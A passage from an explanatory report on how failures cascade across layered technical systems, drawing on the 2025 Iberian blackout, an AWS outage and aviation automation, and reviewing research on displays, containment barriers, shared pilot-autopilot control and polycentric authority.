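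In Spain, the most important link ran from the generators' output back to the voltage, and it started in the electricity market. When the price fell below zero, some wind and solar plants quickly cut their output to avoid losing money, then raised it again when the price recovered. On a grid where such plants help hold the voltage steady, these swings mainly make it harder to match supply to demand. Spain's plants ran at fixed power factors, so the swings also changed the voltage. Traders and plant owners could therefore disturb the grid by responding normally to prices, even without a fault anywhere.

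There had been some sign of this link. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. The rise coincided with changes in cross-border flows and falling solar output. Nobody seems to have foreseen how far disconnections caused by such a rise could spread. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the events of 28 April were the first time that a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators had contributed to a blackout in the continental European grid.

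### Where the accounts differ

Accounts of the AWS outage differ only in detail. Amazon's *AWS service disruptions outage update* dates the DNS diagnosis to 00:26, twelve minutes earlier than the later summary does, and an overview of Howard's talk describes a fault involving all three Enactors instead of two. But AWS wrote or presented all of these accounts, and no outside panel has examined its records as the European experts examined Spain's.

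The Spanish accounts differ more, and the organisations behind them have an interest in the findings. The panel found that several large conventional generators met their target for reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. EPRI questions whether the panel's targets took account of the technical limits of nuclear plants and any exemptions plants had. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own large conventional generators, paid for EPRI's review, which relied on the panel's factual report of October 2025, not its final report. The panel also attributes part of the problem to the rules, which did not specify how quickly conventional generators had to respond and imposed no financial penalty on those that fell short.

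The panel and EPRI also disagree about the countermeasures against the oscillations. The panel considers them successful because the oscillations stopped, while EPRI replies that they treated the symptoms. EPRI estimated the damping ratio, which measures how quickly an oscillation dies away, at 1 per cent or less during four episodes that morning. Good practice is to stay above 5 per cent. The estimates show that the grid was prone to oscillate, but not that the countermeasures failed, because EPRI took its measurements while oscillations were under way. EPRI accepts that the available data cannot show how damping changed after each action.

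Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that one of the countermeasures, switching the direct-current link to fixed power, did not deprive Spain of the European grid's support. It also says, in agreement with the panel, that its automatic defences worked as planned but could not have isolated an incident of this kind.

The panel rejects the popular explanation that a lack of inertia caused the blackout. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and solar panels do not provide it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia would not have kept Spain in step with Europe.

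It is also debatable when Spain's operators lost control. By the table of events, it was some time after 12:32:57. EPRI, however, suggests that operators are no longer in control once the voltage changes quickly in response to ordinary conditions or their own planned actions. Between 10:30 and 11:15, the voltage swung widely, at one point by about 45 kV in five minutes, and some large customers' equipment disconnected to protect itself. By EPRI's test, the operators may have lost control two hours before the blackout, even though they kept the grid running. The test is close to Woods and Branlat's criterion because it concerns whether operators can predict the effects of their actions. But even if they lost control at 10:30, the blackout was not yet inevitable, since they still had time to start more generators.

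### What hindsight hides

At 12:19, the operators faced an oscillation that could have separated Spain from the European grid, while high voltage was a familiar nuisance. They had based their oscillation protocol on an analysis of a similar event in 2016, which they had stopped by reducing exports. The protocol looks like a mistake in hindsight because high voltage caused the blackout, but delaying the countermeasures to protect the voltage would have been hard to justify at the time and could have caused a different blackout.

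Even the official incident criteria gave little warning of the blackout. A chapter of the final report, reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), applies Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. None of the oscillations counted as an incident either.

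Spain had exceeded its voltage limits repeatedly for years, and the grid survived each time. Those overvoltages look like clear warnings now, but people stop reacting to a violation that has never led to serious harm, a danger EPRI calls normalisation of deviance. The operators' experience gave them reason to believe they could handle high voltage, but they could not learn from it how much worse the problem would be with fewer generators available to control it.

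At AWS, switching off automatic failover at 06:52, when monitoring first detected the problem, would have saved nearly three hours. But a failing health check usually means that a machine is broken, and without failover AWS would keep sending customers to broken machines, so engineers first had to establish that the machines were healthy and the health checks were wrong. Engineers also had to understand the problem with the EC2 queues before acting. Throttling and restarting seem obvious in hindsight, knowing that old requests were blocking new ones, but restarting machines during an unexplained failure can easily make it worse.

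### What changed afterwards

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans before switching them back on. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a test of how server management recovers from a mass loss of leases, and throttling based on queue length. Except for the fix to the Enactors, these measures address how the failure spread rather than how it began, so they are useful against other faults too. AWS considers the automation crucial for keeping so many records up to date, so switching it off has a drawback.

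For Spain, the expert panel recommended connecting shunt reactors automatically, having wind and solar plants control voltage wherever possible, and keeping the 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV. It also recommended that grid operators check that plants' protection settings match the rules, and redesign automatic defences to respond to fast changes in voltage. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone adopts them.

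None of this requires new technology. France's grid operator already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. When a fault in Sweden lasted seven seconds in 2022, automatic controls switched 35 such devices in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. For many years, Spain had required wind and solar plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability. According to a presentation five weeks after the blackout (EPRI, 2025), the Spanish operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of that year.

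## Support that shows dependencies and the effects of an action

Operators could not have predicted the overload at AWS from a map of connections alone, so displays for layered systems also have to show amounts, rates and likely effects.

### What operators need to see

The failures described so far suggest four requirements:

| What to show | A case where people lacked it | What a gate coordinator might see |
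|---|---|---|
| The dependencies that matter now | Knight's staff did not know that a flag on incoming orders would start old code | The two gates that are waiting for a late crew |
| How hard the automation is working | Flight crews saw little wrong while one system compensated for another's fault | Every flight is parked on time, but only one of six spare gates is left |
| What the automation will do next | The Lion Air pilots had no display showing when MCAS would act again | The gate program will reassign gates at 15:05 |
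| How an action will spread | At AWS, the repaired database set off a rush of renewals | Towing this aircraft away will delay its next flight by 20 minutes |

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue for much the same list in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. People who work with a machine must be able to observe, understand and predict what it does, and they can't if powerful automation doesn't show what it is doing. The paper adds that automating part of a task creates new dependencies between the people and machines that share it. A new program may therefore make an adequate display inadequate, even if the display itself stays the same.

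Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, draw fourteen rules of thumb for designers from a review of 120 articles. One is that users should be able to predict the automation's future actions. Another is that a display must show how the automation's model of the world is wrong, even when the automation cannot detect the error itself. A designer can come close to this by showing the data a program is using next to other data about the same thing. On the Ethiopian aircraft, such a display could have put the two sensors' conflicting readings side by side and marked the left one as the input to MCAS.

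Eight practitioners tried an early version of the rules on five designs, and thirteen others each used a revised version to assess two technologies. Their comments led to clearer wording. These assessments did not test whether operators perform better with displays that follow the rules, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for such tests. Most of the designs below are also proposals or demonstrations. The main exception is the ecological interface, which researchers have compared experimentally with conventional displays.

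### Drawing the limits of the process

An ecological interface displays the constraints that govern a process, so that an operator can see what is possible as well as what is happening. The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed the approach. A designer first describes the system at several levels, from its physical parts up to its purpose, in what Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. The designer then looks for relationships that must hold between the measurements.

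Suppose water flows into a tank at 12 litres a minute and out at 10, so the volume should rise by 2 litres a minute. A conventional display might give the two flows and the volume as separate numbers. An ecological display could draw the flows as two bars and join their ends with a line, whose slope shows how fast the volume should be changing. If the line slopes but the volume stays the same, 2 litres a minute are unaccounted for. The operator can see that there is a leak or a faulty sensor even though nobody designed an alarm for it.

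The same idea would suit the airport with the closed runway. If 30 aircraft land each hour and 24 leave, the number on the ground grows by 6 an hour, and 9 free parking places will last 90 minutes. If a shortage of crews cuts departures to 18 an hour, the places will last only 45 minutes. A display that combined landings, departures and free places would let air traffic controllers see the jam their landing rate was creating while the runway still looked normal.

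In the 1990s, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run a simulated heating process over six months, three with a conventional diagram of pipes and valves and three with an ecological display. Both groups averaged about the same time on routine tasks, but people with the conventional diagram occasionally took far longer than usual. Consistent completion times matter a lot for control, but the sample was very small.

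The process in that experiment also obeyed physical laws that the designers could draw with confidence. Some constraints in a network of organisations are also physical, such as the space an aircraft takes up on the ground. Others, such as the limit on a crew's hours or the meaning of a flag in Knight's code, were created by people, and designers can draw them only if they know about them. Later work, such as *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021), applies the approach to automation too.

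### Showing effort as well as results

Suppose ice is building up on one wing and the autopilot keeps the wings level by applying a growing correction. The correction is 4, 8 and then 12 degrees at five-minute intervals, and the autopilot can apply at most 20. The pilots' main display shows level wings throughout. A gauge showing the correction, its limit and its recent trend would tell the pilots that the autopilot will reach that limit in about ten minutes. They could then leave the icy air or take over while the aircraft was still easy to fly.

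Such a gauge is simple for one machine with one fixed limit. In Spain, a gauge of idle shunt reactors would have looked reassuring just before the blackout, even though operators could not have connected the reactors in time. A more useful gauge would count only the reserve that operators or automatic controls could bring into use before the system reached its next limit, which requires an estimate of how fast that limit is approaching. Woods cites a 2021 demonstration by Farjadian and colleagues that applied this idea, called capacity for manoeuvre, to flight-deck automation.

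### What's-next diagrams

The automatic functions that fly an airliner can be on or off in up to 16 combinations, and pilots have to work out the current one from indications in different parts of the cockpit. Woods proposes "what's next" diagrams, which would show what each program in a group like this will do next, given everything else going on.

To draw a shared timeline of the programs' upcoming actions, a designer would need each program's current settings, its rules and the conditions that trigger its next action. Software would then calculate when each action is due and place it on the timeline. For the Lion Air flight, the line for the stabiliser might have shown that MCAS would move the nose down five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, and again after every correction until conditions changed.

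This forecast would have been right even though the sensor was wrong, because a program with fixed rules acts on a false reading as predictably as on a true one. Its next action can therefore be easier to forecast than the process it controls. The pilots would have known about the action in advance, but they would still have had to recognise that it was a mistake.

Forecasting gets harder when programs respond to one another. If five programs each have two possible next actions, there are 32 combinations after one step and 1,024 after two. Woods wants diagrams that show the view outwards from one operator's position, others that cover a whole region, and a time window that changes with events. He says that for large systems there are currently "custom examples but no tooling". NASA has evaluated a narrower version in a flight simulator, a display that draws the aircraft's expected path for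 the next five minutes based on the current settings of its automation.

Operators may also want to choose when a program acts. *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains* (Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish train controllers who can let software set several track switches in a row. The controllers mostly leave this function off because it interferes with how far ahead they plan or makes extra work when they have to cancel it. A diagram of the software's next actions would show them earlier where those actions conflict with their plans, but it would not remove the conflict.

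### Consulting an air traffic controller

A program that detects that it needs help could also send the operator a well-timed question. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, bases its design for a future air traffic control system on this idea. The program solves conflicts between aircraft, while the controller sets goals, makes longer-term plans and deals with other organisations.

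The design builds on the Joint Control Framework, a method that Lundberg and Johansson devised for describing how people and automation share control over time. An analyst marks each point at which someone perceives something, decides or acts, and places it on one of six levels:

| Level | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The overall situation | Safe and efficient traffic in this airspace |
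| 5 | Desired effects | Distance between aircraft, little delay |
| 4 | Trade-offs | A shorter route against a safety margin |
| 3 | Plans | Turn the aircraft left or right |
| 2 | Carrying out plans | The details of the turn |
| 1 | Physical state | Positions on the radar screen |

The result resembles sheet music, with six lines for the levels and time running from left to right. The analyst stacks the lines for the controller and the program to see whether a question arrives at a level the controller is already working on and leaves enough time for an answer.

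Nylin and colleagues work through a case in which two aircraft will pass less than the required 5 nautical miles apart. The exchange has four steps:

1. The program finds that the shortest solution is to turn one aircraft slightly right. This would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. The program has no authority to arrange an exception with that sector's controller.
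2. The program works out whether to ask its own controller for help, when to ask and how to put the question.
3. The controller sees a request for an exception to the boundary rule, with a note that the program has found no conflicting traffic next door. The controller decides whether to ring the neighbouring sector, then replies.
4. If the answer is yes, the program turns the aircraft right. Otherwise it turns the aircraft left, which is safe but longer.

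The request in step 3 shows the controller the dependency on the next sector and the reason for crossing the boundary rule. If it only asked whether to turn left or right, the controller would have to study the radar picture and work out why the choice mattered.

Suppose that the program needs an answer by 15:20 and that controllers always get at least two minutes to reply, so it must ask by 15:18. The controller has also set a limit that questions may appear no more than ten minutes before an answer is needed, so the program cannot ask before 15:10. Between 15:10 and 15:18, it looks for a quiet moment, judging workload by signs such as eye movements and activity on the controls. If the controller is busy until 15:15, the question appears then. If the controller is busy until 15:19, the program does not ask and turns the aircraft left.

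Nylin and colleagues restrict the design to situations that are not critical, so a missed question adds only some extra miles. Their case comes from a scripted scenario in a traffic simulator, and they do not report a trial with controllers. They conclude that the controller would not need to monitor the program in order to take over, because their score contains no such activity. But this is an assumption of the design rather than a result, and it holds only if the program recognises every situation it cannot handle. Jalaeian and colleagues maintain that automation cannot reliably do this. MCAS, for example, would never have triggered a request for help, because nothing was wrong according to its rules.

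The controller also has to trust the note about traffic in the neighbouring sector or spend time checking it. Here the telephone call provides a second check, because the neighbouring controller can see that traffic. Without such a check, a conveniently worded question could lead the controller to approve with little thought.

### Tracing a bad recommendation before deployment

Designers can look for some dependencies before anyone uses a system. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes drawing the activities of people and programs side by side, marking each point where information passes between them, and listing how each exchange could fail. An analyst then traces each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

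The paper's example is a hypothetical AI system that recommends where in the landing queue to place an aircraft making an unplanned landing. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

Larwood and colleagues describe what happens when the controller cannot understand the system's recommendation. At first the controller loses time and gets no benefit. If this keeps happening, the controller may ignore the system even when it is right, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. They identify two possible causes of the problem: data near the edge of what the system was designed for, and a recommended order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the data.

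As an example of the second cause, suppose flights A and B are due to arrive almost together, and the program always puts the earlier one first. In four successive forecasts, flight A is ahead by 5 seconds, behind by 3, ahead by 4 and behind by 6, so the recommended order reverses three times. If the controller passes on every change, the gate program may reassign gates three times, and ground staff may move equipment back and forth. A controller who waits for the order to settle prevents this, but has to do extra work to decide which changes to ignore.

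An engineer can reduce the problem by having the program keep its current order unless the other aircraft is at least 30 seconds ahead. This eliminates all three reversals. However, the program will also keep a slightly worse order when one flight really is 20 seconds ahead. Larwood and colleagues recommend this general approach, called hysteresis, and warn that a chain of unstable steps may amplify a disturbance.

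Their analysis is a demonstration on paper and covers only the exchanges the analyst has drawn. It could have led Knight's engineers to ask what else used the flag, but only if somebody had thought to include the old code.

### Maps that age and screens that fill up

Even a complete map soon goes out of date. Lundberg and Johansson point out that two aircraft that need the same runway depend on each other only until one is clear of it. A ten-minute-old map of such links may be worse than none, because it still looks authoritative. Software can keep a map current by recording which programs exchange data, and can show when each link was last used. But a map built this way leaves out links that are not in use, such as Knight's link between the flag and the old code, which had carried nothing for years before it caused the losses.

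More information also takes time to read. When engineers added a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft well in advance, controllers had a new window in addition to all their old ones, and in an urgent situation they had to choose which to consult. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues note that such a tool does not guarantee that controllers will notice a conflict, because the traffic keeps changing and controllers must also keep scanning it themselves. They cite a training scenario in which a controller concentrated on one process and missed a problem developing on the runway.

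Filtering a display can make it far easier to read, but it can also hide information the operator needs. Suppose that 8 of an airport's 200 links matter at the moment. A filter that shows 10 links, including 7 of those 8, hides one that the operator needs. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend organising data so that the overall pattern and the details are both visible, without removing anything. This is good advice for a few dozen links, but it is hard to see how it would work for a cloud service with hundreds of thousands of records.

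Forecasts have a similar limit. Predictions of conflicts between aircraft become less accurate the further ahead they extend, partly because wind forecasts are uncertain, so some conflicts that the tool detects early never happen. Controllers use their experience to decide which predicted conflicts to act on. A tool that forecasts how an action's effects will spread is itself automation, and its value depends on what operators do when it is wrong.

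### Nurses with good and bad predictions

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment reported in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

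The participants worked with four versions of the display:

- the patient's data without help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone also improved or worsened performance, but by less.

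The AI did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily by themselves. Yet when shown its misleading predictions, the nurses consistently rated emergencies as less worrying and stable patients as more worrying. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey and colleagues think the errors arose because the AI changed how the nurses assessed patients, rather than from laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the machine.

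The annotations were a kind of explanation because they pointed to the data behind a patient's condition. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises the result by calling explainable AI no guaranteed fix. A different explanation might work better, such as one showing which data the AI had ignored. The weaker effect of annotations alone fits a warning by Jalaeian and colleagues that the more strongly a display asserts a conclusion, the more harm it can do when the conclusion is wrong. However, the same research group produced both the result and the warning.

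Nearly all the participants were students, and they judged records of past patients, whom they could not examine or discuss with a colleague. Nurses on a ward might catch more errors, or fewer if they were tired and busy. Each judgment also concerned a single patient, so the study does not measure how well people use forecasts of effects that spread between layers. But a coordinator who sees a forecast of gate delays faces a similar problem, because the forecast arrives before they have formed their own view.

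### Testing operators and displays together

An average score can hide the harm from bad predictions. Suppose a tool adds 6 points to an operator's score when it is right and subtracts 11 when it misleads. If it misleads in one case out of 20, the average gain is (19 × 6 − 11)/20, or about 5.2 points. The average stays positive until the tool misleads in more than 35 per cent of cases. If the misleading cases include the rare emergencies that the operator is there to handle, a positive average is a poor reason to install the tool.

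Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on difficult cases, including ones where the AI does well, moderately or badly, and reporting the results for each group separately. Testing each alone would have missed the main finding about the nurses, whose strengths seemed to complement those of the AI.

For a display that forecasts airport delays, such a test could present the runway closure with three different forecasts: one that is correct, one that omits the link between crews and gates, and one that is ten minutes out of date. Gate coordinators would work with each forecast, and a comparable group would handle the same events without one. Assessors would record what the coordinators expected to happen, how soon they noticed an error and whether they still had time to clear the gates. Air traffic controllers and crew planners should also take part, because the display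 is meant to help with dependencies between layers, and the test would otherwise miss what happens when several people act on the same wrong forecast.

These tests are slower and more expensive than running a program on stored data, and they cannot include every possible error. Morey and colleagues also warn against simply correcting each fault that a test reveals, because the correction may introduce others. If coordinators don't notice that the link is missing from the forecast, adding it will help only with that link. Showing when the forecast last matched events at the gates could help them notice other errors too, and a second round of tests with different errors would show whether it does.

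## Containing failures and sharing authority between layers

A forecast helps operators only if they can still act on it. Designers can make this possible by building barriers that stop or slow the spread of a failure, and by deciding in advance who may act when a barrier is not enough.

### Barriers and their side effects

A barrier lowers the average number of further failures each failure causes, or lengthens the time between failures. It usually works by cutting off or delaying something that another layer may need.

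Slack is most wasteful on ordinary days, when the spare capacity goes unused. Suppose a runway can handle 30 aircraft an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and landing times vary at random, if *a* aircraft arrive each hour, each spends an average of 1/(30 − *a*) hours waiting and landing. That is 10 minutes with 24 arrivals an hour, 20 minutes with 27 and a full hour with 29. Scheduling only 24 leaves the runway idle a fifth of the time, so managers have a reason to add flights. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, describes a general pattern of this kind, in which leaders use each improvement to do more and do it faster. Buffers can also build up a backlog that causes problems later, as the queue of expired requests did at AWS.

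Throttling limits how much work enters a system. Air traffic managers do this when they hold flights at their departure airports, where the waiting aircraft occupy gates. In software, programs tend to resend refused requests. If a request passes through three programs on its way to a database, and each program makes up to three attempts, one click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a database that is already overloaded. Engineers can avoid this by letting only one program retry and making it wait longer after each failure.

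Splitting a power grid into islands keeps a fault in one region away from the others, but each island must then balance its own supply and demand. Suppose the north generates 6,000 megawatts and uses 5,000, while the south generates 4,000 and uses 5,000. Within seconds of a split, the north has to cut 1,000 megawatts of generation and the south has to disconnect customers using 1,000 megawatts. Software engineers similarly divide customers among separate copies of a service so that a fault affects only some customers, but they then have to pay for spare capacity in every copy.

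Load shedding disconnects some customers to save the supply for the rest. It can backfire if it responds to the wrong quantity, as it probably did in Spain, or if it disconnects something the grid needs. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to some gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations.

Trading halts give people time to find out why prices are moving. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, do so again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. Nobody can sell during a halt, so traders who expect one may sell sooner. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. The rule closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it. Prices might have fallen that far without the rule. Halting a single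 share can also disrupt trading in funds that hold it, because traders can no longer work out what the funds are worth.

In a staged release, engineers install new software on a few machines and wait before continuing. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without staging it, and the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But a small trial misses rare faults. If a fault crashes one server in 200 each day, a one-day trial on 10 servers has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. Staging also delays urgent repairs and leaves old and new versions running side by side, which is dangerous if they respond differently to the same message, as Knight's servers did.

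Falling back to the last known good state is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first. However, the other layers have changed since then. If an airport restores its 14:00 gate plan at 15:00, the plan may send flights to gates that are now occupied. When Knight's staff removed the new code, they spread the fault to seven more servers. Engineers can reduce this risk by rehearsing the fallback with the neighbouring systems running.

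### How much control is left

Barriers give operators time, but operators must still have some way to respond. The range of response a controller still has is called capacity for manoeuvre. In *Resilient Flight Control* (2021), Farjadian and colleagues built a flight control system around this capacity. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) explains how to calculate it and describes tests with people.

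An actuator is a device that moves a control surface such as the elevator, and it can move only so far. If *u* is its current movement and *u*ₘₐₓ is its limit, the share of its range still available is

c = 1 − |u|/uₘₐₓ

An elevator that has used 2.25 of its 3 units has a quarter of its range left. For an aircraft with several actuators, the calculation takes the smallest fraction of range left on any actuator at each moment, averages these values over the time since the fault (using a root mean square), and compares the result with a desired reserve.

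When something damages the actuators, the pilot and the autopilot divide the response:

1. The pilot notices the fault and estimates how much of the actuators' effectiveness remains.
2. The pilot decides how closely the aircraft must still follow its commanded path. Relaxing this demand preserves some control range for the next problem.
3. The pilot enters the decision as a number, μ.
4. The autopilot keeps flying the aircraft and adapts to the damage, using the pilot's estimate and μ.

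The autopilot treats the last part of each actuator's range as a buffer. If the buffer begins at *b* and the autopilot wants a movement *w* beyond it, the system commands

(w + μb)/(1 + μ)

Suppose the buffer begins at 2.25 and the autopilot commands 2.85 out of a maximum of 3. With μ = 0, the full command goes through, leaving 5 per cent of the range unused. Setting μ to 1 reduces the command to 2.55 and leaves 15 per cent, while setting it to 5 reduces the command to 2.35 and leaves about 22 per cent. The aircraft follows its path less closely as μ rises, which the researchers call graceful command degradation.

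Farjadian and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter with faulty actuators. When the pilot gave suitable inputs, the system kept the largest possible reserve with little degradation and followed commands satisfactorily. Eraslan and colleagues had ten people set μ with a joystick lever while a simulated F-16 had two faults, which cut its actuators' effectiveness to 20 and then 15 per cent. The shared system followed its commands better than three autopilots working alone and kept more control in reserve.

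These results support the division of labour less than they seem to. A sound and a coloured line indicated each fault and its severity, and the participants had learned in training which μ suited each single fault. The software estimated the remaining effectiveness, so the participants did not have to diagnose anything. One of the rival autopilots also used the μ formula, but its μ was fixed at 50, while people could choose only values from 1 to 20. A fixed value within that range might have done nearly as well as a person. The experiment shows that a well-chosen μ helps an autopilot, but it does not show that a pilot in a damaged aircraft could choose one.

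### Handing over before the reserve is gone

Many autopilots disconnect when they can no longer control the aircraft, which forces the pilot to take over at the worst moment. Eraslan and colleagues cite the loss of American Eagle flight 4184 near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994. Ice had built up on the wings while the autopilot was flying. The ailerons, which control roll, suddenly deflected, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled out of control. All 68 people on board died.

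In a separate experiment, Eraslan and colleagues tested when an alarm should tell a person to take over. Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, used a joystick to keep a dot on a moving target after a fault made the simulated aircraft harder to control. One alarm sounded when the remaining control range began to change abnormally fast, by about three standard deviations from its normal rate. The researchers compared it with an immediate alarm and a late one:

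| Alarm | Delay after fault | Tracking error over the test | Rise in error just after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Based on control range | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |
| None, autopilot continues | – | 478 | – |

The late alarm clearly produced the worst handovers. The alarm based on control range produced the smoothest, although overall error was not significantly lower than with the immediate alarm. With a milder fault and only three participants, alarm timing made no clear difference to smoothness. Participants responded to a sound and did not watch the control range themselves, so the experiment tested alarm timing, not a pilot's judgement.

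The autopilot that never handed over had the largest reserve and the worst tracking error, because it barely used its controls. A large reserve can therefore mean that a controller is failing to act, so operators need to see the reserve next to the results.

A more gradual handover would start while the automation still works. If ice were building up on a wing, for example, the pilot could feel how the aircraft responds while some capacity to correct remained, instead of having to supply the whole correction at once. Designers could also transfer one function at a time, such as giving the pilot the steering while the automation keeps controlling speed.

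*Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* reverses the usual roles. The pilot flies, while the automation monitors the flight and intervenes if the aircraft approaches a loss of control. This keeps pilots in practice, and they don't have to take over suddenly. But the automation must intervene only when needed. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two fatal crashes by activating on false sensor readings.

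### From shared water to shared control

The layers of an airport belong to different organisations, and nobody has authority over all of them as a pilot has over an aircraft and its autopilot. The idea of polycentric control for such cases comes from the study of government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom worked with Vincent Ostrom and Charles Tiebout as they developed the concept of polycentric systems for metropolitan areas, where many public bodies with overlapping territories provide services. She also studied public and private water producers in California who drew on the same groundwater. Each had a reason to pump more, but overpumping let seawater into the supply they all needed.

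Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports evidence against the common view that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government takes charge. In laboratory games, letting people talk reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, even though game theory predicted that talk would change nothing. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world also challenged the presumption that governments always manage resources better than the users. This doesn't mean that users always do better, or that they need no courts or governments behind them.

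In *Hollnagel's test*, Woods and Branlat cite Ostrom's work on shared resources. The shared resource here is in effect the system's capacity to respond. Spare gates, hospital beds and reserve crews can run out if each unit protects its own supply. Woods borrows Ostrom's idea of reciprocity, in which a unit gives up some of its limited resources to help another and trusts the other to return the help.

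Reciprocity between units, such as sharing reserves, helps most when trouble strikes one unit at a time, so it helps less in a cascade, which strikes many together. Suppose two airlines each keep one reserve crew. On a given day, each needs no reserve crew with a probability of 70 per cent, one with 20 per cent and two with 10 per cent. If their needs are independent and they don't share, at least one airline runs short on 19 per cent of days. If they share, they run short only when they need more than two crews between them, which happens on 5 per cent of days. But if the same storms always hit both airlines equally, they run short on 10 per cent of days whether they share or not.

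Ostrom's cases are also a weaker analogy for fast systems. Farmers who share a canal can watch one another, talk and punish cheating over many seasons. Brokers whose programs trade 1,500 times a second can't negotiate during a failure, so they have to agree beforehand on who will stop what.

### Delay and the right place to act

Several centres with partial authority still need to know which of them should act on a given problem. *Striving for safety*, by the psychologist John Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015), addresses this by considering delay. It describes an organisation as nested control loops, much as Hollnagel describes air transport. The slower outer loops combine information over longer periods and act mainly by setting goals and limits for the loops inside them.

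A controller with old information can make matters worse by correcting too strongly. Suppose an airport has had ten aircraft too many on the ground for some time. Every ten minutes, a manager adjusts landings to remove 80 per cent of the excess in the latest report. If the report is current, the excess falls to 2 and then to 0.4. If it is twenty minutes old, the manager keeps correcting for aircraft that have already left. The airport has about 16 too few after 40 minutes and about 22 too many after 80, and the swings keep growing. With reports that old, the swings die away only if the manager corrects less than about 62 per cent of the reported excess each time. Distant controllers, who work from older information, therefore have to correct gently and are too slow for fast events.

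People close to the work have the opposite weakness, because they may see too few accidents to notice a pattern. Flach and colleagues give the example of falls in fast-food restaurants, which occur at a rate of about 4.1 per 100 full-time employees over two years. A restaurant with 25 such employees would see about one fall in that time and could easily blame it on carelessness. Researchers who studied 36 restaurants found that 25 used floor cleaners containing enzymes, which need cold water. Of the employees using these cleaners, 62 per cent reported using warm or hot water, which stops the enzymes from working. The researchers discovered this by chance while studying how slippery the floors were.

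In a later essay, *Polycentric Control*, Flach concludes that organisations facing fast or uncertain events will be more stable if they give more discretion to people close to the work. Where work is stable, he favours more control from above, because people with long and broad experience are less likely to overreact to a passing change. He gives commercial aviation and nuclear power as examples of stable work.

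This is good general guidance, but it works better when applied to individual tasks than to whole industries. Certifying an aircraft takes years and draws on the whole industry's experience, while a bird strike on the same aircraft leaves the crew seconds to respond. A power grid needs local automatic protection that acts at once, but someone with a view of the whole grid should choose and check the settings. In Spain the protection was local and fast, but some plants' settings did not match the rules.

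### Graceful extensibility

Woods drew these ideas together in a theory that he published in 2018. Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to stretch its responses when a surprise reaches the limits of what it can normally handle. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, set out its ten propositions, which in plain terms are:

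1. Every unit, whether a person, a team or an organisation, has limits on how far it can adapt.
2. Some events will fall outside those limits.
3. Every unit can therefore run out of responses, and needs a way to extend them when that threatens.
4. No unit can manage this risk alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can enlarge or reduce the capacity a unit has left.
6. As units pursue their own goals, they put pressure on others, which then change how they balance their goals.
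7. A unit needs one kind of capacity for ordinary demands and another for demands near its limits, and each constrains the other.
8. Every unit sees and acts from one position in the network, and no position is best for everything.
9. Each unit's view is partial, but it can learn more by comparing different views.
10. Units normally misjudge their own capacity and have to keep correcting that judgement.

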